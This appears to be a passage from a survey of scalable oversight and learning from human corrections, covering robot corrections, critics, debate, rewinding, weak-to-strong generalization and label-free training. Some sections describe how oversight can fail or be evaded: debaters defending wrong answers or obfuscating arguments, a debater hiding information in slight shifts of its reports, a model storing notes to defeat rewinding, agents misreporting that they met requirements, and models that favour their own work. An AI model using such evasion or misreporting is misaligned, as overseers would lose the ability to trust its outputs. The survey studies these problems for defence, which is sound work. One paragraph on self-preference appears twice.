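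On the phone charger task, training with DAgger reduced the policy's success rate from 90% to 63%. Imitating imperfect corrections can evidently make a good policy worse. Treating each dimension separately made no difference to success on that task, but on the bag of snacks, a version of BEE with one limit for all dimensions did much worse.

But BEE measures whether people's corrections are consistent, not whether they're right. If an operator always tilts the charger slightly the wrong way, the spread in that dimension is small and BEE holds the policy close to the mistake. The task reward counteracts this because it depends on whether the charger is in the socket. A clinical note has no such reward, so a doctor's consistent false belief would look like the most reliable correction. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are rare, and they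 leave training with several operators to future work.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence takes another approach in RECAP (2025), which *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as combining demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions through *advantage-conditioned* training. In that paper's own version of this training, a value model estimates how close the robot is to success before and after each short sequence of actions. If the estimate rises by more than a threshold, the sequence is labeled "good". The policy trains on actions together with their labels, and in use it receives the label "good" as an input so that it produces such actions. Bad attempts can then stay in the training data without becoming targets. This protects against poor corrections only if they must pass the same test, instead of being labeled "good" because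 a person made them.

Chen and colleagues generate corrections without a person. Their system proposes alternative actions for moments in failed attempts, predicts where each would lead, and trains on the most promising one. It averaged 81% success on seven real tasks, compared with 40% for imitating the original demonstrations.

### Inferring the goal behind a push

A correction can also be evidence about what the person wants from the whole task. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to people pushing a robot's arm. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup high above a table and someone pushes the arm down. The robot in the paper infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table, and it keeps the cup low for the rest of the way. A robot that treated the push as a disturbance would return to its old height as soon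 as the person let go, and one that imitated the push might learn to dip at that one spot.

As in coactive learning, the goal is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height and its distance from people. The robot smoothly bends its planned path to extend the brief push into a complete corrected path. It then compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights towards the features of the corrected path, much like the preference perceptron.

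A push can have unintended side effects. Someone who pushes the arm down may also move it slightly closer to themselves, and the robot would then learn a preference for staying near them. A later method by the same group therefore changes only one weight per push. People also misjudge how hard to push. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that such methods can overshoot when a correction is too strong. Its own method learns what a person considers safe from only the direction of each correction, such as "left" or "right".

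### When no available goal explains the push

All of this assumes that the robot can represent what the person cares about. Suppose its only features are height and distance from people. If someone pushes the arm away from a vase, the robot attributes the push to whichever of those features changed. It may wrongly conclude that the person wants the cup higher, and it won't learn to avoid the vase.

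In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates how well its best explanation fits. Methods of this kind commonly assume that the probability of a push is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is how much sense the push makes under a given goal and $\beta$ is how closely people's pushes follow their goals. If $r$ is 2 points higher under one goal than under another, the push is 7.4 times as probable under the first goal when $\beta = 1$, but only 1.2 times as probable when $\beta = 0.1$. The robot estimates $\beta$ from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. When a push makes little sense under any of the robot's goals, the estimate is low and the robot barely changes its weights.

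A low $\beta$ can mean that a feature is missing or that the person pushed clumsily. Learning little from the push is sensible in both cases, although it leaves the vase in danger. A push that fits a wrong goal well is harder to handle. If the easiest way to avoid the vase is to push the cup straight up, the push looks exactly like a request to carry the cup higher, and $\beta$ won't be low enough to reveal the mistake.

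Xie and colleagues obtain a firmer guarantee from stronger assumptions. The direction of each correction rules out some of the remaining candidate safety rules. Suppose for simplicity that every correction eliminates half of them, and that any rules the person would accept make up at least a thousandth of the original set. After ten corrections, less than a thousandth of the set remains. If the person still needs to correct the robot, no rule in the set can be right, and the method reports that the robot lacks a suitable one. The actual method also has an upper limit on the number of corrections if learning succeeds, and in the experiments learning took a few tens of corrections. But the argument assumes that every correction points towards safety. A single push in the wrong direction can eliminate the right rule, and the method may then attribute the person's mistake to the robot's features.

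A person's explanation can supply a missing feature. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person takes over and also explains the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recorded movement into a small program containing a condition for when the rule applies and a cost for breaking it. The system then checks that the program would have triggered before the takeover and that it assigns a higher cost to the robot's behaviour than to the person's. If the program fails either check, the vision-language model revises it. In later attempts, the robot considers several possible movements and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

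In a simulated task with a coffee mug, this raised success to 84% after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger reached 28% in the same experiment. The researchers also derived the rule "avoid colliding with the steam handle" from a single correction, then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. The robot avoided the collision every time.

The program can only refer to positions and shapes that the cameras capture, so it can't represent corrections that depend on force or a hidden physical property. Passing the checks shows only that a program fits the recorded takeovers, and several different reasons may fit the same few takeovers. If no program passes within the allowed revisions, the system keeps the last one, even though the checks showed that it doesn't explain the correction.

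## Helping people correct work they cannot check alone

Someone watching a robot arm can usually see that a mug is about to tip over, but someone reviewing a long proof, or a report that an AI agent compiled from dozens of websites, may read every line and still miss a mistake. Researchers have therefore tried to help correctors, mostly by having AI do part of the checking.

Help with checking should raise $d$, the share of wrong drafts that the corrector repairs, by enough to outweigh any rise in $h$, the share of right drafts that the corrector spoils. A tool that reports ten errors, five of which are not real errors, can easily raise both.

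### Critics that point out errors

A *critic* is a model that reads a draft and lists its faults. The person no longer has to find the faults but still has to judge whether each one listed is real. A critic therefore helps only if it finds errors that people miss and people can recognise its false alarms.

In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries. These included some written by models and some that people had written to be misleading. Readers who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than readers who didn't.

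McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried the same with computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained the critic partly on code into which contractors had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its reviews to human reviews 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

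A programmer who doubts a reported bug can run the code, but many people who correct work have no such test. This makes it hard for them to distinguish a confident false report of an error from a correct one.

A critic can also fail because the task is too hard for it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports simulations in which one model answers a question and a second model, usually a smaller one, challenges the answer and then accepts or rejects it. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first model had never changed.

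| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

Haiku's approval was a useful sign of correctness on the science questions, where 94% of the answers it accepted unchanged were right, compared with 51% of the rest. On the harder exam, the figures were 15% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. Newer models will know more, but developers will also want to use them on harder work.

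In another test on the science questions, the researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 6% of the time. When they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model, this rose to 9%, though the increase could again be due to chance.

### Reading the record of an agent's work

An AI agent that does a task on the web usually leaves a *trace*, a record of its steps and stated reasons, with screenshots of the pages it visited. A person who can't redo the task might still be able to check the trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft, in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

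In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of the twelve, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether finished answers were correct. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each kind of summary came with its own questions, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. But the participants' explanations suggest that the type of summary also mattered. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that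 the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
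|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 35 and 37 right judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display, so the new display lowered $h$ slightly and left $d$ unchanged. However, people felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted with the new display. With so few participants, the time saving could be chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero.

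Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green check marks added to this false confidence. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so it showed a green check mark even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Few people would do that every time they use an agent.

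Explanations can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

### Splitting a claim into checks

One participant in the third study trusted that the agent had searched thoroughly but could not check this, saying "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Splitting a large claim into small parts generally has this weakness. The person can judge each part, but someone must also check that the parts cover the whole claim.

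Small errors in judging the parts also add up. If a judge assesses each step of an argument correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of approving all the steps in a valid 20-step argument is only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Saunders and colleagues ran experiments in 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

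Zhang and colleagues worked out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. They start from *interactive proofs*, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier*. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who can make mistakes.

The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as keeping a speaker's two sessions from overlapping. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the list has $J$ requirements and the schedule violates one of them, a correctly performed check finds the problem with probability $1/J$, regardless of the model's answers.

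The theory needs three numbers for each check:

- $q$ is the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. In the example, it is $1 - 1/J$.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly.
- $a$ is the lowest probability that an honest model supplies what the check requires.

To catch a false claim, the check has to hit the problem and the person has to perform it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. The probability that a false claim passes is therefore at most

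$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

If these numbers are the same in every round, a false claim survives $n$ checks with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. This bound holds even if the model lies and adapts its answers to earlier questions. The person chooses an acceptable risk in advance, such as 5%. They reject the claim at the first failed check and accept it once $\bar q^{\,n}$ falls to that level. If the claim is true and the model is honest, the person accepts it with probability at least $(ac)^n$.

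Adding checks to a review lowers the acceptance rate for both false and true claims, so a review can be too long as well as too short. In one of the paper's numerical examples, reviews of 2 to 11 checks meet the targets of accepting at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. Longer reviews reject too many true claims because each check is another chance for a careless mistake.

A second example compares several small checks with a single large one. Suppose a model claims that two matrices multiply to give a third. A person can do the whole multiplication, or can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes much less arithmetic and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would get the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time, and so would accept at most 6.2% of false claims.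 With five of the quick checks, the person would accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones. But these rates come from a made-up formula for how effort and difficulty affect accuracy. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, a person doing it would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones, making it the better choice.

The schedule shows how badly random checks can work when errors are rare. With 100 requirements and an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly, $\bar q$ is 0.991, and the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk down to 5%. By then $(ac)^n$ is practically zero, so the theory no longer guarantees that a flawless schedule would be accepted. Going through the whole list twice would work better, because it takes only 200 checks and catches a single conflict 99% of the time if the organiser's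 mistakes are independent.

No people took part in the paper's experiments, so nobody knows what values of $c$ are realistic. An average success rate wouldn't establish one, because $c$ has to hold for every answer the model might give, including true answers that it presents confusingly. The theory also applies only to claims that are definitely true or false.

### Two models arguing before a judge

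In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. Suppose one model argues that 300 pages of medical records show an untreated infection, and the other argues that they don't. The first cites a laboratory result, and the second cites a later test showing that the result came from contamination. This narrows the disagreement to the later test, which may be all the judge has to read to settle it.

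Debate has worked well in experiments on reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges difficult questions about stories they hadn't read. People who had read the story argued for two different answers and could show the judge short quotations. The judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they had a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot to defend its own draft is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

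Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they answered without any arguments.

In these experiments, one side always argued for the right answer, and a quotation from the story could often show which answer that was. In real use, both models may be wrong. Even if one is right, it may be unable to show where the other went wrong. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument so large and complex that the honest one knows it contains a flaw but can't find it.

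### Questioning one model and rewinding it

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate relies on an honest debater in situations where we don't know whether any model is honest. Their method needs only one model, which may be lying. It relies on being able to save the model's state and restore it later, so that the model has no memory of what happened in between.

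Suppose a model reads a company's records and concludes that the company broke a certain law. A person could reach the same conclusion by answering thousands of small questions about individual documents, but that would take too long. In simplified form, the method works as follows:

1. The model works out its own answer to every small question, and the verifier saves the model's state.
2. The verifier has the model prove that its conclusion follows from those answers.
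3. The verifier picks a few of the small questions at random and asks the model for its answers, restoring the saved state before each question.
4. A person answers the same few questions, and the verifier rejects the conclusion if the answers differ.

Because of the rewinding, the model answers each question without access to the others. It cannot adjust an answer to fit earlier questions, so it can do no better than if it had committed to all its answers beforehand. The verifier also uses rewinding in the second step, to check a long proof by reading small parts of it.

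A few random questions are enough only if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the answers change. If the true conclusion would stay the same even if 10% of the answers changed, then a model that claims the opposite must have got more than 10% wrong. The chance that 29 random questions all miss those errors is less than 5%. But many important conclusions aren't robust. Random questions would probably miss a single email that proves the company broke the law, or a single overlap that ruins a conference schedule.

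To test the method, Guan and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. For a computation that would have needed 67 million of the program's judgements, the method needed about 76 and took an eighth of the time. For computations with fewer than about seven million judgements, it was slower than making every judgement. The proof doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind, as an agent with internet access might. The method also treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, so it can't detect the judge's false beliefs.

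### How a debater can win honestly and still mislead

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) raise a different objection in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Even if the honest side wins and the verdict is correct, the debaters still choose which true things to tell the judge, in what order and in what words. Suppose a doctor uses a debate to decide whether the dose in a note is right. A debater could win with true arguments that also make one manufacturer's drug look good. The doctor would correct the dose but might then favour that drug in the next note.

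Holland and colleagues use a mathematical model of debate to show how a debater can convey unrelated information without losing. One debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the other can challenge any of them. The judge rules against a report only if it is off by more than a set tolerance, so the first debater can encode information by shifting each report slightly up or down. Each shift conveys very little, and halving its size cuts the information to about a quarter. But the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can convey a lot.

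The proposed remedy is for the opponent to check runs of consecutive reports for a persistent bias in one direction. This leaves less room for such shifts but gives the judge more work, and it addresses only this one strategy. Rewinding wouldn't solve the problem either, because its guarantee also covers only whether the output is right.

### Judging research proposals

All these methods eventually reach a question that the person can answer, such as whether two sessions overlap or what a test result shows. A research proposal may have no such question. A critic could still help if its judgement were as good as an expert's. Baig and colleagues set out to measure this with TASTE.

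A language model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers from the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion.

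For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. All the other models, including the newest ones tested, scored within that range.

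Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

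Deferring to a critic at this level would make an expert less accurate. If a researcher who is right 77% of the time deferred to a coin-flipping critic on a random quarter of the pairs, their accuracy would fall to about 70%. However, TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has carried out the projects to see who was right. One reader of Baig and colleagues' post calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and resources.

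### Models that prefer their own work

A critic may also be biased towards its own drafts. If a developer asked a model with this bias to decide whether a person's edit improved its draft, the model would reject some good edits and keep its own errors. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced models were no less inclined to favour their own work and sometimes more so. Hiding who wrote which version may not be enough, since a model could still favour its own style.

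A developer might ask a model to decide whether a person's edit improved its draft. A model that favours its own work would reject some good edits and keep its own errors. Greater ability may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced models favoured their own work no less than other models did, and sometimes more. Hiding who wrote each version may not be enough, since a model could favour its own style without recognising the text as its own.

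## Training past the accuracy of the human labels

Even with a critic or a debate to help them, correctors will get some answers wrong. A model trained on their labels can end up more or less accurate than those labels, depending largely on whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Suppose annotators judge whether the conversation with the patient supports each edit to a clinical note, and a fifth of the edits concern drug doses. The table shows how accurate a model would become with unlimited labels, assuming it can recognise dose edits and always gives the more probable label.

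| Wrong labels, dose edits | Wrong labels, other edits | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 40% | 15% | 80% | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 0% | 88% | 80% |

In the first two rows, right labels outnumber wrong ones for both kinds of edit, so the errors average out. In the third row, most labels on dose edits are wrong, so the model gets every dose edit wrong, including the 40% that the annotators got right. In the last row, the labels are more accurate overall, but the model is no better than before and is less accurate than the labels it was trained on.

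In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found the same contrast with simple classifiers trained on science questions. When they flipped labels at random, the classifier became substantially more accurate than its labels. When it was trained on equally accurate labels from a weaker classifier, whose mistakes it could reproduce exactly, it barely improved on them.

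### A small model in place of the person

Those classifiers were a side experiment in a larger OpenAI project, which asked whether people could train models that know more than they do. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the person:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This is the *weak supervisor*.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, with some errors, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
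3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%.

The student can outperform its supervisor even if the supervisor's errors aren't random, because the student already has a lot of knowledge from pretraining and the labels mainly have to specify the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge as an explanation. A student with 60% accuracy and a supervisor with 70% accuracy can produce a model with 75% accuracy if their knowledge differs.

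The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Improvement with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Higher, mainly for large students |
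| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points |

The last task is the closest to learning from corrections, and it had the worst results.

The remedy for the language tasks was a *confidence loss*, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for fine-tuning. The student's prediction is $f$, the weak supervisor's is $f_w$, and $\hat f$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss trains the student towards a weighted average of $f_w$ and $\hat f$. Suppose the weak supervisor gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, but the student's prediction rounds to 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. If the student is wrong, the loss reinforces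 its mistake.

The length of training also matters. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding that moment required correct labels. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training too long on weak labels.

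### Would it work with people?

Burns and colleagues point out that their experiment may be easier than the real problem, partly because language models learn from human text and so are good at predicting human errors, whereas the students had no such practice with small models' errors. To test what happens when copying is easy, they added the weak supervisor's answer to each question. The PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

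The other difference is that the pretraining data probably included people doing similar tasks well, so knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to bring out. A test with images suggests that such examples aren't the whole explanation. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled photographs for a student that had learned only from unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered 42% of the performance gap (PGR).

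The researchers suggested checking the results with human supervisors, such as third-graders, but most later work has still used small models as supervisors. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels do harm. They trained a classifier to predict which questions the large model can already answer, and used the large model's own labels for those. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. It usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which one was best, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for annotators.

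Evidence with real human labels is scarcer. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60% of the time on the test posts and 53.8% on 48 posts that the researchers then used as examples for a language model. The model reached about 80% with correct labels and less with the human ones. This is a harsh test, since a model can learn little from 48 labels that are barely better than chance. It doesn't show how a model would do with thousands of labels from competent people who share a few false beliefs.

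### Labels that predict one another

If human labels are poor enough, it may be better to do without them. Wen and colleagues developed *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels the examples itself. It looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true".

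The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. The developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

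Consistency alone isn't enough to identify the correct answers. Suppose the model has to decide whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than hacking a program's tests. Answering yes to both is consistent, and so is answering no to both. The model chooses yes only because those answers fit what it learned about the word "harmless" from its training text.

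The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama models on different labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |

In the last task, each human training label came from one person and each test label came from a vote of four people, so a mistake most people make would count as correct. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did worse on maths and code.

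ICM can't find a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. In one test, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. A single correction from someone who likes such poems would have provided more information than ICM did.

It is also unclear how much the search itself contributes. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones, presumably because the examples made the task clear. A simple method that feeds the model's answers back in as examples and removes contradictions closed 83% to 100% of it. But when the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points, while the label-free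 methods they tested mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Larger training sets probably teach the model new things, which its own labels can't do.

They also found that the misconceptions test leaked information. Its consistency rule relied on the correct labels, so once the model recognised one false answer to a question, it could label other false answers to it correctly too. When they ran the original ICM code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and someone without correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

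In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on harder material. When maths problems included a professor's opinion favouring a randomly chosen answer, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, which was a consistent pattern but not the one the researchers had asked for. Most methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic.

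*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherent labels are often right. Such labels have a short description under the pretrained model, which is the best available summary of a huge amount of data. That is a good reason to trust coherent labels on familiar questions, but a false belief common in the data may also have a short description.

### Majority answers as targets

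For questions with a short final answer, a simpler approach is to ask the model many times and treat its most common answer as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers per question for the vote, gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched the majority and 0 to the rest, and trained the model by reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training on those same problems without their solutions. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. A weaker model that solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training solved none afterward.

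As with the independent annotators in the first table, a majority vote over a model's attempts helps if the model is right more than half the time. But if a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one only 40% of the time, a vote over 65 attempts is wrong about 95% of the time, and more attempts make it wrong more often.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from the chance errors of a small sample. If $V$ is the chance that a sample of answers has a different majority from the one that endless sampling would give, then the target is wrong with probability

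$$U = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the model's usual answer is right,} \\ 1 - V & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Sampling more answers reduces $V$ but doesn't change the share of questions on which the usual answer is wrong, and those questions can't be identified from the votes. The paper's method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, which limits the damage from sampling but doesn't help when a large majority of the votes are for a wrong answer.

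*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that repeated training of this kind drives the model towards the answer it gave most often at the start. Yet Zuo and colleagues' models ended up more accurate than their initial majority votes. This may be because the theorem treats each question separately, whereas in practice learning from one question also changes the answers to others.

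That influence can also be harmful. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. In the paper's simulations, models that started out confident never collapsed, but a confident model can still be wrong. *JURY-RL* (2026) selects an answer by vote and uses a proof checker to decide whether to accept it, so the method works only for questions the checker can handle.

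### Disagreement between models as a warning

A model's own votes can't expose an error that it makes every time, but a different model might. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. If the answer $y$ to question $x$ has $T$ tokens and the second model gives them probabilities $p_v$, the surprise is

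$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.05, it is 20. In one example, Llama answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen gave "1942" a low probability, which flagged the error. The check takes little compute because the second model only processes the answer and does not generate one.

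Another measure is the second model's uncertainty at each token, regardless of which token the first model chose. The table compares both measures with the first model's own uncertainty for some of the model pairs. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | First model | Second model | First model's own uncertainty (better of two measures) | Second model's surprise | Second model's uncertainty |
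|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MMLU | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Averaged over all pairs on MMLU, surprise scored 0.73 and the first model's own token-level uncertainty scored 0.59. On TriviaQA, the first model's uncertainty was already a good warning and sometimes the best one. Gains on GSM8K were modest. On MMLU, the second model didn't have to be stronger than the first to be useful, and models of similar size from different families worked well.

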